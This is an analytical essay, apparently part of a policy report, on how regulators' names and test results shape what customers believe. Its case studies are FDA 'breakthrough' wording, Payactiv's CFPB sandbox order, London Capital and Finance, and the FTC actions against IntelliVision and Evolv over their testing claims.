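On balance, the written proof adds little to the fact that a firm took part, because it records what the firm completed rather than how its product performed. The exit report can tie a firm's reputation to the findings, but only for customers who see all of it and have some idea of how strict the authority was. The Commission could help other customers by letting authorities publish key findings without the firm's consent and by requiring them to state which requirements the system met. Some firms would then stay away. But the EU can ask for more openness because it can offer participants protection from fines and faster conformity assessments, which is more than they get from a program that only tests their models.

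## How customers read a regulator's name: drug labels, Payactiv and London Capital and Finance

A supermarket manager who sees a start-up's written proof of sandbox testing and thinks the product passed has misread a true statement. Researchers have studied this kind of mistake mainly in medicine and finance, where they can describe one product in several ways and ask people what they believe about it. The participants are usually members of the public rather than corporate buyers. But because only the wording changes, a selection effect can't explain the results, though it might explain those of the fintech funding studies.

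### One word on a cancer drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug a "breakthrough" therapy if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and preliminary evidence suggests that it may substantially improve on existing treatments. The drug then often gets a faster review. In everyday English, though, a breakthrough is a major and definite advance. Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015) notes that the FDA had used the word in every press release announcing such a drug's approval.

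Krishnamurti, Woloshin and colleagues (2015), in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, measured what the word does to readers. According to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015), they recruited 597 Americans online, with an average age of 36. Each participant read one of five descriptions of a fictional lung cancer drug modeled on a real one:

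- the facts alone, including that the drug met the criteria for the designation
- the facts plus the word "promising"
- the facts plus the word "breakthrough"
- "breakthrough" plus a caution that continued approval "may be contingent" on later trials confirming a benefit
- "breakthrough" plus a caution that continued approval "is contingent" on those trials

Of those who read only the facts, 11% rated the drug very or completely effective. Adding "promising" raised this to 23%, and adding "breakthrough" raised it to 25%. The share who thought the evidence was strong or extremely strong rose from 43% to about 60%.

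This is unusually clear evidence of a halo effect. Both groups had read that the drug met the criteria, so readers of the "breakthrough" description learned nothing extra about it, yet they rated the same evidence as stronger. An investor who pays more for a sandbox firm, by contrast, may have learned something from the regulator's choice.

Another of the trial's results is much weaker evidence. When asked to choose between two newly approved drugs for a potentially deadly condition, 92% of participants picked the "breakthrough" drug. Medical Xpress described the other drug only as meeting the breakthrough criteria, but Dartmouth Health's *FDA "Breakthrough Drugs"*, the trial's entry in a public registry, gives the wording of the question. The question said the second drug had shown early promise but had not been "shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms". Participants saw no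 such warning about the first drug, so they may have been avoiding the warning rather than responding to the word "breakthrough". The result is better evidence that people are less likely to choose a drug described frankly when the alternative is described favorably.

Outside the experiment, a patient who hears only that a drug is a breakthrough learns something, but it's unclear how much. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reviews conflicting studies. One found large benefits in a sample of nine cancer drugs. Another compared 58 new drugs and found no significant difference between those with and without the designation. A third found that designated cancer drugs did better on only two of four scales of clinical benefit. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found that two-thirds of the approvals of designated drugs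 from 2013 to 2023 relied on surrogate markers, such as tumor shrinkage, instead of direct evidence that patients lived longer or felt better.

The FDA told Live Science that its press releases were factual and that this language was "intended to inform of the designation only" (Live Science's *Doctors to FDA*). That may well be the intention, but the trial measured how readers understood the language. In an editorial published with the study, two of the journal's editors urged Congress and the FDA to abandon terms like "breakthrough". Two of the researchers had a commercial interest in the subject because they had started a company that provides information about the benefits and harms of drugs.

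Professional training may not offer much protection against such misunderstandings. Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers?* reports that doctors in a 2016 follow-up study also misunderstood the designation. Many patients depend on those doctors. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 women with breast cancer and found that few knew the FDA had more than one route to approval. Some thought "approved" meant that a drug's benefits outweighed its risks, while others thought it meant the drug was better than the standard treatment. They coped with the uncertainty by trusting their physicians.

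### What an explanation corrects

A regulator could keep the flattering word and add a caution. In the breakthrough trial, 31% of those who read the word without a caution wrongly believed that the drug had been "proven to save lives". The share was 16% among those who also read that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials, and 10% when the caution said "is contingent". Each description had only about 120 readers, so the gap between 16% and 10% could easily be chance, but the drop from 31% is less likely to be.

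The FDA has run similar experiments on drug websites. One version used the language of doctors' labels: "An improvement in survival or disease-related symptoms has not been established." Another said in plain English that nobody yet knew whether the drug helped people live longer or feel better. According to preliminary results in FDA's *Accelerated Approval Disclosures on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Websites* (2022), the plain version improved understanding, but understanding remained low overall. The same document cites a survey of websites for drugs with accelerated approval, which found that 27% did not disclose that type of approval. FDA's *Completed Research Projects* lists two later studies in which disclosures in television advertisements reduced misunderstanding of claims about cancer drugs.

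An explanation can also be accurate but omit the fact that people misunderstand. Craven (2026), in *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs*, describes a survey in which 1,597 people who had been treated for cancer read a disclaimer proposed in US legislation. It stated that a drug had only conditional approval for a limited population, lacked "full approval" and could be withdrawn at short notice. Afterward, 52% believed that the drug had been extensively tested for safety, and 56% believed the same for efficacy. The disclaimer didn't mention how much testing there had been, so readers had to infer that from the phrase "full approval". Every group in the survey saw a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the wording helped a little or not at all.

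Telling people what evidence is missing seems to work better. For *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla asked 1,105 American adults in May 2025 to imagine being a woman with advanced lung cancer whose doctor tells her about a newly approved drug. After seeing a table of its benefits and risks, 67% said they would probably take the drug. After they read a brief statement about one gap in the evidence, the share fell to 57%. The most effective statement was that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumors, and that its effect on how patients feel or how long they live was unknown.

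However, the share of participants who were certain that the drug would work fell only from 37% to 35%. Every participant also answered the same questions before and after reading a statement, and no control group answered twice without reading one. Some may have changed their answers because seeing a new warning and then the same question suggested that they should. The majority who would still take the drug weren't necessarily confused either, since the woman in the scenario had already tried two treatments and had a 10% chance of surviving five years.

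General disclaimers are the least effective. American dietary supplements carry a notice that the FDA has not evaluated their claims. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarizes a review of 11 studies, which found that people mostly failed to notice the disclaimer or said it didn't change their opinion. Many still believed the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it hadn't. According to MM+M, many consumers dismissed the notice as companies' protection against lawsuits, but FDA approval did make products seem safer.

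In *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, Green and Armstrong (2012) found no evidence that consumers benefit from government-mandated disclaimers. The later drug experiments show that this is too pessimistic as a general rule, though it fits supplements well. The supplement disclaimer may be less effective because "not evaluated" gives readers nothing specific to worry about. The no-endorsement notice that NIST requires of face recognition vendors has the same weakness. A buyer would learn more from a sentence giving the product's rank and stating that the test has no pass mark.

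### When people hear that a product is regulated

The FCA tested the effect of its own name in 2025, before taking on broader powers over cryptoassets. Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, asked 10,817 people to divide an imaginary £1,000 among Bitcoin, two stock funds, a high-risk derivative and cash. They told one group that cryptoassets were not regulated in the way most financial products are, and three groups that the FCA regulated them. Of those three, one got no further details, one got an explanation of which protections applied, and one got that explanation plus more information about how cryptoassets work and their risks.

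The group that heard cryptoassets were unregulated put an average of £137 into Bitcoin. The other groups put in £12 to £18 more, or about 9% to 13%. Those who had read an explanation did not differ significantly from those who hadn't.

Some of this increase may have been reasonable, because regulation in the experiment meant that firms had to meet FCA standards and keep customers' assets separate from their own, which is useful to investors. But regulation did not give them access to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which repays customers of some failed firms. Among people told that Bitcoin was unregulated, 43% correctly answered that the scheme didn't cover it, compared with 39% of those told only that it was regulated. Only about 45% of people who read the explanation answered correctly, even though it stated that the scheme did not apply.

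People who wrongly believed that they could use the compensation scheme or complain to the financial ombudsman put about £27 more into Bitcoin. This is a correlation, and crypto enthusiasts may be more inclined to assume that they are protected. The money was also imaginary, and Belton and colleagues warn against reading the amounts as forecasts. But only 36% of the group told that cryptoassets were unregulated could later identify their status correctly, so the effect on people who noticed the message may be larger than the average suggests.

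A regulator's name doesn't always make a product more appealing. In *Nonsmokers’ responses to new warning labels on smokeless tobacco and electronic cigarettes* (Popova and Ling, 2014), 483 adults who didn't use tobacco saw advertisements with various labels, including "FDA Approved". That label lowered the perceived harm of snus, a tobacco pouch placed under the lip, from 7.4 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, but had no significant effect on the perceived harm of e-cigarettes or moist snuff. Even the snus result is doubtful, because the changes did not differ significantly among the labels. Interest in a free sample didn't differ either. In interviews for *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults*, young people who didn't use tobacco showed little interest in FDA-authorized e-cigarettes. A regulator's name probably matters more to people who already want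 a product and are looking for reassurance.

### Payactiv's "approval order"

Payactiv, a company in San Jose, California, lets employees draw earned wages before payday and recovers the money from their next paycheck. If an advance counts as credit, the Truth in Lending Act requires the provider to disclose what it costs. In November 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published an opinion that some advances were not credit, such as those that were free to the employee. The CFPB invited providers that charged small fees to apply for a decision on their own arrangements, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

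That December, the bureau issued Payactiv a "sandbox approval order" confirming that the program described in it did not involve credit. The order protected the company for two years from liability under the act and its implementing regulation, as long as Payactiv complied with the order's terms in good faith. The bureau had answered a question about a legal definition and did not decide whether the product was good for workers or better than a competitor's.

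Payactiv nevertheless described itself as "CFPB-approved". American Banker's *CFPB terminates Payactiv's sandbox approval order* reports the company's account that it discussed the phrase with the bureau and changed it in early 2021 to "approval order from CFPB". The new phrase was literally true, because the bureau called the document an approval order. But a worker choosing a wage-advance app would have had trouble telling the two phrases apart.

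On June 3, 2022, the bureau's enforcement office told Payactiv that it was considering whether to recommend ending the order because of public statements "wrongly suggesting" that the bureau had endorsed the company or its products. The CFPB announcement does not quote or date these statements, so it's unclear whether the officials objected to the old phrase, the new one or something else.

Payactiv told the bureau on June 21 that it planned to change its fees. The order covered only the existing product, so the company would have needed an amendment. It instead asked the bureau to end the order, which the bureau did on June 30. Payactiv's chief executive, Safwan Shah, said the company had withdrawn so that it could quickly offer workers more free options. His explanation is compatible with the bureau's account, since a company that may soon lose its protection has less reason to go through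 a review to keep it.

The bureau had also changed its mind about such arrangements. In May 2022 it called its sandbox and its "no-action letters" (promises not to take action against a company over a particular product) ineffective, according to Payments Dive. The previous October, a group of 96 organizations and individuals had urged it to regulate wage advances as credit. In June 2022 it ended a no-action letter to Upstart, a lender that used an automated model to decide who gets a loan and at what price, also at the company's request. The bureau wrote that it "has never endorsed Upstart's model" and that the public might take the letter to mean the model complied with the law against discrimination in lending. The dispute over Payactiv's wording may therefore have given the bureau a convenient reason to end an order it no longer wanted.

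Neither company's case shows whether customers believed the government had endorsed the product they were using. But Payactiv's case shows that a firm can make a narrow legal decision sound like general approval by shortening it. It also shows that correction can be slow, as the bureau's formal warning came 18 months after the order.

### London Capital and Finance

The costliest British example involved an ordinary authorization rather than a sandbox. London Capital and Finance (LCF) sold "mini-bonds", loans that the public makes to a company and can't resell on a market, and promised interest of up to 8% a year. In 2016 the FCA authorized LCF to give corporate finance advice. LCF did not need authorization to issue its own bonds, so the FCA's permission did not cover the business that brought in nearly all the money.

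LCF went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2019. It had raised about £237 million from 11,625 bondholders, according to Elizabeth Gloster's *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2020). The administrators initially warned that investors might get back as little as 20% of their money. In 2024, a High Court judge found that the firm had been a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money.

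LCF's marketing prominently stated that the FCA authorized and regulated the firm. This was true, but readers could easily assume that the FCA regulated the bonds too. Many bondholders told Gloster's investigation that the statement had reassured them. Gloster called this the "halo effect" and concluded that the FCA had not paid enough attention to it. FCA staff objected to LCF's promotions several times, and LCF changed them and carried on selling. The staff treated each case as an advertising problem and did not ask why a firm with hardly any regulated business wanted to be authorized.

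Gloster found that FCA staff wrongly told some people who called to check on LCF that the FCA regulated the bonds or that the compensation scheme protected them. An investor who read the advertisement and then checked the firm with the regulator could therefore have ended up more misinformed.

Authorization also let LCF issue its own investment advertisements. In the UK, a firm that isn't authorized generally needs an authorized firm to approve them. Removing every mention of the FCA from LCF's brochures would have reduced the reputational benefit of authorization, but LCF could still have issued its own advertisements.

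It's impossible to say how much of the £237 million was invested because of the FCA's name. Investors also saw a high interest rate, heavy online advertising and a claim that the bonds qualified for a tax-free savings account. People who have lost money may also remember official reassurance more clearly than their own interest in an 8% return. A single failure among the roughly 60,000 firms that the FCA regulated doesn't show that authorization is a useless sign of quality. LCF shows only that a dishonest firm found authorization worth getting for a business the FCA would not examine.

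In January 2020, before Gloster reported, the FCA temporarily banned firms from marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors, and a year later it made the ban permanent. It also accepted all nine recommendations Gloster addressed to it, including one to train staff to consider a firm's whole business, regulated or not. Since 2021 it has pressed firms to give up permissions they don't use and has canceled some itself. Removing permissions addresses the halo more directly than a disclaimer would, because a firm that loses its authorization can no longer truthfully advertise it. The government compensated most bondholders for 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000 each, so taxpayers bore part of the loss.

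### Rules against claiming official approval

Long before these cases, legislators and regulators expected firms to exploit official status. Their rules generally let a firm state its status but forbid it to present this as approval.

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through "clearance", which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under an FDA regulation, any representation is misleading if it "creates an impression of official approval" because a device has gone through this process. The Investment Advisers Act forbids registered advisers from implying that a federal agency has "sponsored, recommended, or approved" them. The FCA's handbook bars firms from claiming, "expressly or by implication", that the regulator has approved their affairs.

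| Status | A firm may not suggest | A firm may still state |
|---|---|---|
| US device clearance | That the FDA has officially approved the device | That the FDA has cleared it |
| US adviser registration | That a federal agency has approved the adviser or judged the adviser's abilities | That the adviser is registered, if it doesn't misrepresent what this means |
| UK financial authorization | That the FCA approves of the firm's affairs | That the FCA authorizes and regulates the firm |

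Even statements that regulators permit can mislead customers. A patient is unlikely to know the difference between "cleared" and "approved", and LCF needed only the permitted British phrase to reassure investors. The FCA requires firms to include that phrase in letters to ordinary clients about regulated business. Customers have therefore learned to expect it from respectable companies, and may trust it when a firm uses it to advertise an unregulated product.

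Other British rules address this problem more specifically. Firms must not "indicate or imply" that they are authorized for business that their authorization doesn't cover. FCA guidance also asks a firm that names the regulator in an advertisement to make clear which matters it mentions are unregulated. Similar guidance was already in force when LCF was selling its bonds. Someone still has to notice the misleading impression and stop the firm, and the FCA noticed the problem at LCF several times before it stopped the company.

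Some American rules add an explanation to the ban. Advisers must give clients a brochure, and if they call themselves "registered" in it, they must add that registration does not imply a certain level of skill or training. This statement is better than the notice on supplements because it addresses the inference that clients are likely to draw. But clients read it in a long document, often after they have chosen an adviser. In the crypto experiment, fewer than half the people who read a short, explicit explanation answered correctly about compensation, so the brochure's statement probably corrects only some of the clients who see it.

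For tobacco, US law goes further and prohibits marketing a product as FDA-approved. Popova and Ling's results only weakly support the idea that this label would make people think tobacco is less harmful. But their participants didn't use tobacco, and a smoker looking for a safer product might react more strongly. The ban also does little harm to honest companies, because the FDA does not approve tobacco products as safe, so no company could truthfully make the claim.

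It's hard to measure how well these bans work, because nobody can count the claims that firms decided not to make. The bans give officials a simple case against the crudest false claims, and regulators can also use general laws against deceptive advertising, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done with AI vendors. But a ban on false claims of approval would not have helped the readers in the breakthrough trial, since the FDA itself put the word "breakthrough" in its press releases. The CFPB likewise issued a document called an "approval order" and then objected that the public might take it for approval. Spain's government gave "diplomas" to the firms that finished its AI sandbox. An agency that doesn't want to be quoted as endorsing a product could start by giving its programs and documents names that don't suggest approval.

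## IntelliVision and Evolv: marketing claims set against government testing

Bans on claiming official approval don't cover a company that exaggerates what its product can do or loosely describes a real test. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against two American companies that sell AI security products, IntelliVision and Evolv, over their marketing. The government test results for IntelliVision's face recognition software were public, while Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, kept its most awkward test results from the public.

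### How NIST tests face recognition

Vendors send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own collections of photographs. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above some threshold. An error is either a false match (also called a false positive), where the software matches photos of two different people, or a false non-match, where it fails to match two photos of the same person. On a home alarm panel, a false match could let in a stranger, and a false non-match locks out the owner.

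Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a vendor could make either number look good by letting the other get worse. A fair ranking compares vendors' false non-match rates at the same false match rate. NIST has one test for checking a person against a single photo and another for searching a database, and it publishes the results under the vendor's name.

NIST also measures whether error rates differ between groups of people. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, NIST found that many algorithms produced significantly more false positives for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men.

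A low average error rate can hide such differences. Suppose a program makes one false match in 100,000 comparisons for Polish men and one in 5,000 for Nigerian women (invented figures). If most of the test photos show Polish men, the program will look excellent overall, even though its error rate for Nigerian women is 20 times its rate for Polish men. A company that claims both high accuracy and freedom from bias therefore needs evidence for each.

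### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold its facial recognition software to manufacturers, system integrators and other large customers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart-home panel that people unlock with their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and had been trained on "millions of faces". In presentations to trade customers, the company claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

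IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's results showed that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 19, 2023, none of the algorithms was among the 100 best for false non-matches. The company did somewhat better at searching databases, where its 2022 algorithm ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

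These results were damaging because the marketing was so absolute. They might not have hurt a company that had claimed decent accuracy and moderate differences between groups. They also don't show that the software was unusually bad, since a rank doesn't measure how far a product is behind the leaders, and differences between groups are common among the algorithms NIST tests.

In December 2024, the FTC announced its complaint, alleging that the claims about top accuracy and millions of faces were false or misleading because IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. The FTC also alleged that the claims about bias and the promise that nobody could fool the system with a photo or video were false or unsubstantiated.

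IntelliVision settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations in court. The FTC received no public comments on the settlement and approved the final order 5–0. The order bars the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is, how well it works for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and how well it detects fakes. The company must also have competent and reliable testing to support any claim it makes on these points. Each violation can cost it up to $51,744, Biometric Update reports.

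Publication of NIST's results did not stop IntelliVision's claims, which stayed on its website for at least four years after it first submitted an algorithm to NIST. The apple seller in Grossman's example is not allowed to lie, but IntelliVision's customers had no such guarantee until someone with the power to act compared the website with NIST's tables.

But the published NIST results did give the FTC evidence against the claim of top accuracy. NIST had already tested the software of dozens of competitors, which the FTC would otherwise have had to do itself to dispute that claim. The results mattered less for the other charges. An advertiser needs evidence before it makes a factual claim, so the FTC could object to the promise about photos and videos just by showing that IntelliVision's own tests were inadequate.

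The FTC did not allege that IntelliVision advertised its participation in NIST's tests, so the case isn't an example of a firm using a government's name to promote itself. It does bear on whether outsiders can learn anything about a firm from its participation. A buyer who took IntelliVision's three rounds of submissions as a sign of careful marketing would have been wrong, though one case isn't enough to establish how often that inference fails. The FTC also did not identify any customer who was misled. Manufacturers considering building the software into their products could have checked its rank in a few minutes, but it's unclear whether any did.

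### The edited report on Evolv's scanner

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a scanner called Evolv Express. People walk through it without stopping or emptying their pockets, and it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of what they carry. Evolv says its AI can distinguish weapons from phones and keys. Schools make up half of its business, according to the FTC.

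The dispute over Evolv's testing began with a 2021 trial by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. NCS4 tried out the company's scanner at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio, and Evolv paid a fee, as all companies in the program do. NCS4's public report gave the scanner 2.84 points out of 3. In a March 2022 press release, Evolv announced "excellent scores overall", and a company blog post described NCS4 as a "fully independent third party". IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv's chief executive at the time, Peter George, also cited the score to investors on an earnings call.

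IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment and has criticized Evolv for years, obtained a longer, private version of the report through a public records request. NBC Chicago found that the university had released it by mistake. The private version was 52 pages long and the public one was 25, according to *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* (Keller, 2025).

BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, published in November 2022, revealed the contents of the longer version. The scanner had scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives and had missed them in ten of 24 walkthroughs (42%). Ten misses are too few to give a precise error rate, but they are enough to contradict George, who had said Evolv had the signatures of "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

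Both scores could be correct. The overall score was an average over 41 areas. If large knives were one of those areas and all areas counted equally, a perfect 3 for knives would have raised the average only from 2.84 to 2.88. A school that saw only the average could not have guessed that the scanner had a serious weakness.

Emails showed that Evolv employees used "track changes" in drafts of the report to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives. NCS4 replied that it had used the feature to collect feedback and had not let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv later denied changing the results and said it offered the complete report to all serious prospective customers.

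Evolv also argued that publishing its scanner's weaknesses would show attackers how to get past it. That is a reasonable concern, and BBC News did not report which knives got through. But Evolv could have published the 1.3 score without naming the knives, and it could have kept the weaknesses secret without advertising that the scanner had none.

### The UK authority that hadn't tested it

Evolv told BBC News for the same article that a British government body, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, had tested its scanner too. The Home Office would neither confirm nor deny this, so the public had only Evolv's word for it. The body later became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of the security service MI5.

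On February 20, 2024, Evolv published a long rebuttal of its critics. It said that tests by outside experts, including the NPSA, had all found the scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". Evolv has since changed the wording, but Raby's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024), from an investor's lawsuit against the company, quotes the original.

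BBC News reported on March 13 that the NPSA doesn't do this type of testing. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Evolv replied that it had talked to the NPSA and updated the press release to "better reflect the process taken". In the new version, Evolv (2024) states that Metrix NDT, a company it had commissioned, "tested and validated" the scanner against the NPSA's "Discriminative Metal Detection Standards".

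Metrix also objected to this. It told BBC News that it had tested the scanner but that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system", because judging the results was not its job.

The word "standards" is also misleading. The NPSA's *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* explains that the method covers how to test a scanner and sets no minimum level of performance. The NPSA expects site operators to decide from the results whether a product suits them. Metrix therefore could not have found that Evolv's scanner met an NPSA performance standard. The revised press release nevertheless kept the word "validated" and the sentence saying that all the tests found the scanner highly effective.

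Evolv paid a private company to take measurements using a method written by a government body, then presented that body as having done the testing and formed a favorable opinion. Evolv had not joined a government testing program. This is safety-washing, whether deliberate or careless. It also shows that a public body can gain a reputation for approving products just by publishing a way to measure them.

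### The FTC's case against Evolv

The FTC filed its complaint against Evolv together with a settlement on November 26, 2024. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the two charges, one of which was that Evolv had made false and unsubstantiated claims about how well its scanner worked. The FTC alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that at higher settings the false alarm rate rose to as much as 50%.

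The other charge concerned the university's report. According to the FTC, Evolv called NCS4 fully independent without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the exercise, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.

Neither Ferguson's summary nor the FTC's announcement mentions the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). The evidence against the claim about the NPSA comes from BBC News' reporting and the NPSA's description of its method.

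A court approved the settlement in December. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making any claim about testing or test results, even by implication, unless it has reliable evidence that the claim is true. This rule would cover a hint that a government had validated the scanner. The order did not require Evolv to pay anything.

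Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel them. The order excluded schools that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying it, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after the first 45 days. These exclusions make sense if the FTC wanted to help schools that had relied on Evolv's marketing rather than their own experience, though the order doesn't give a reason.

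Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement published in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings.

### Schools and the New York subway

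In October 2022, a student at a high school in Utica, New York, stabbed another student with a knife that had reportedly gone through an Evolv scanner undetected. Officials increased the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a false alarm rate of 50%, according to the FTC. The school eventually switched to ten metal detectors.

New York City tried Evolv's scanners in its subway for a month in 2024. The trial produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, according to OECD's *AI Weapon Scanners in NYC Subway Yield False Positives*, a machine-written summary of press reports. If those were all the alarms, about nine in ten were false. Evolv's chief executive had said beforehand that the technology wasn't suited to subways, so the result may reflect the city's choice of location more than how well the scanners work in a stadium.

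Schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, recorded many more scans, 145,460 over seven months. The scanners flagged 33,515 possible threats, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. Cera and Koppelman report these figures, which they got through a public records request, in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. About one scan in four set off an alarm, and about one alarm in 270 was for a weapon. These rates would disappoint a school that expected students to walk in without stopping, though a school that cared only about finding weapons might think the trouble worthwhile.

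None of these figures shows how many weapons the scanners missed. The subway trial found no guns, which could mean that nobody carried one past a scanner or that the scanners missed several. Testers in a controlled exercise know what they are carrying, so NCS4's 24 walkthroughs with knives could show how often the scanner missed them, while 145,460 scans of students could not. Buyers therefore need to see the detailed results of such exercises, including the sensitivity setting, which affects both how many knives a scanner catches and how long the lines are.

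### The notice on Thruvision's test

Thruvision, a British company that makes a competing scanner, announced in October 2025 that its product had been tested under a related NPSA method, which covers threats in general rather than just metal ones. Thruvision's *NPSA Testing Update* (2025) states that the method "is not pass/fail" and that the NPSA "does not endorse or approve specific products". It adds that the NPSA is confident that the company followed the method and that the results accurately reflect the scanner's performance.

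A buyer learns much more from this than from Evolv's press release. The NPSA confirms that the measurements are accurate but lets buyers judge the product themselves, and security professionals can ask to see the results. "Not pass/fail" is also more specific than the notice on dietary supplements, though nobody seems to have measured whether security buyers understand it.

The announcement could still improve the scanner's reputation more than the test justifies. Thruvision says the test showed that its scanner "has capability" for finding mass casualty threats on people who keep their coats on. Without a minimum score, it's unclear how badly a scanner would have to do to lack that capability. Xtract One, another competitor, uses nearly the same wording about its own scanner, including the notice, so the NPSA probably supplied the text. Xtract One also describes the NPSA's equipment catalogue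 as the British government's "official listing of tested security products", which sounds more like approval than the notice does.

The notice also applies only to the NPSA's method. After a nonprofit funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration tested a Thruvision scanner at San Diego's airport, Thruvision called the test "a further important validation" of its technology, according to Alliance News. Metrix had objected to the word "validation" when Evolv used it.

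In July 2026 Thruvision announced that a second scanner had been tested using the NPSA's method, and again included the notice. *Thruvision upbeat on UK testing of WalkTHRU screening system* (White, 2026) reported that the company's shares were up 3.7% that afternoon. A single small trade could have caused the increase, so it may not have been a reward for participation. The shares cost only 0.7 pence each, and the rise of about 0.025 pence was about half the 0.05 pence gap that dealers have quoted between buying and selling prices.

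### Whether investors or buyers relied on the claims

There is no direct evidence that any investor bought Evolv's shares because of the claim about the UK authority. Raby's complaint notes that the price fell by 13 cents, or 3.5%, on the day BBC News exposed the claim, but does not compare this with the rest of the market or with the shares' usual fluctuations. The price fell much further when Evolv disclosed inquiries by regulators, dropping 13% on news of the FTC's inquiry and almost 16% on news of one by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

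The second of those drops came on February 20, 2024, the day Evolv published the claim. If the NPSA's name impressed any investors that day, the much larger drop hid the effect.

Raby did not need to show that investors had read the press release, because the lawsuit relied on a legal presumption that the price of an actively traded share reflects the company's public statements. Under that presumption, anyone who relies on the price indirectly relies on the statements. Courts accept this presumption in place of proof of reliance, but it doesn't show that the NPSA's name persuaded anyone.

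Evolv agreed to pay $15 million to settle the investors' claims, about 9% of the estimated maximum damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The court gave preliminary approval in April 2026. The claims covered the product, its testing, contracts and accounting, and Evolv had admitted in October 2024 that it had recorded some revenue incorrectly. No one can say how much of the $15 million was for statements about testing, or for the one about the UK in particular.

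A second settlement, with shareholders who sued on the company's behalf, deals with marketing more directly. Its terms, set out in Evolv's *Form 8-K* (2026), require the company's top lawyer to discuss claims about the scanner with its advertising lawyer or marketing chief at least once a year, and the board to review compliance with the FTC's order. The court preliminarily approved the settlement in August.

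Evolv says that buyers choose its scanner for its performance, not because of marketing, and that many test it in their own buildings first. There is some support for this. Cera and Koppelman interviewed school security directors who planned to keep their scanners after the FTC's action. One, in Madera, California, had asked law enforcement officers to walk through with "every weapon imaginable" before trusting the machine. The schools entitled to cancel accounted for only about 4% of Evolv's recurring revenue, by the company's estimate. However, a fund affiliated with Cera and Koppelman's publisher owned Evolv shares, so the publisher stood to gain from a favorable article.

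Customers who stay after a scandal may also have little choice. Utica's superintendent said the district could not afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools, even though he believed they did not find knives. New customers are better evidence that the scandal did little damage. Evolv added 70 in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). But those customers may have chosen Evolv for the scanner, its list of famous users or some other reason.

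Evolv seems to think that official names help sell its products. In June 2026 it announced that the US Department of Homeland Security had designated its bag scanner a "Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology", a status its walk-through scanner already had (SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026)). The designation limits a seller's legal liability after a terrorist attack, so it has value apart from any effect on reputation. Evolv's decision to advertise it is only weak evidence that customers care about it.

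School districts' purchasing records may offer better evidence. Many American districts must release these records on request, including the scores that officials gave to competing bids. A researcher could check how often officials cited a government or university test as a reason to buy the scanner, and whether they had asked to see the full results.

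## Pre-release testing of frontier AI models: the agreements and what is disclosed

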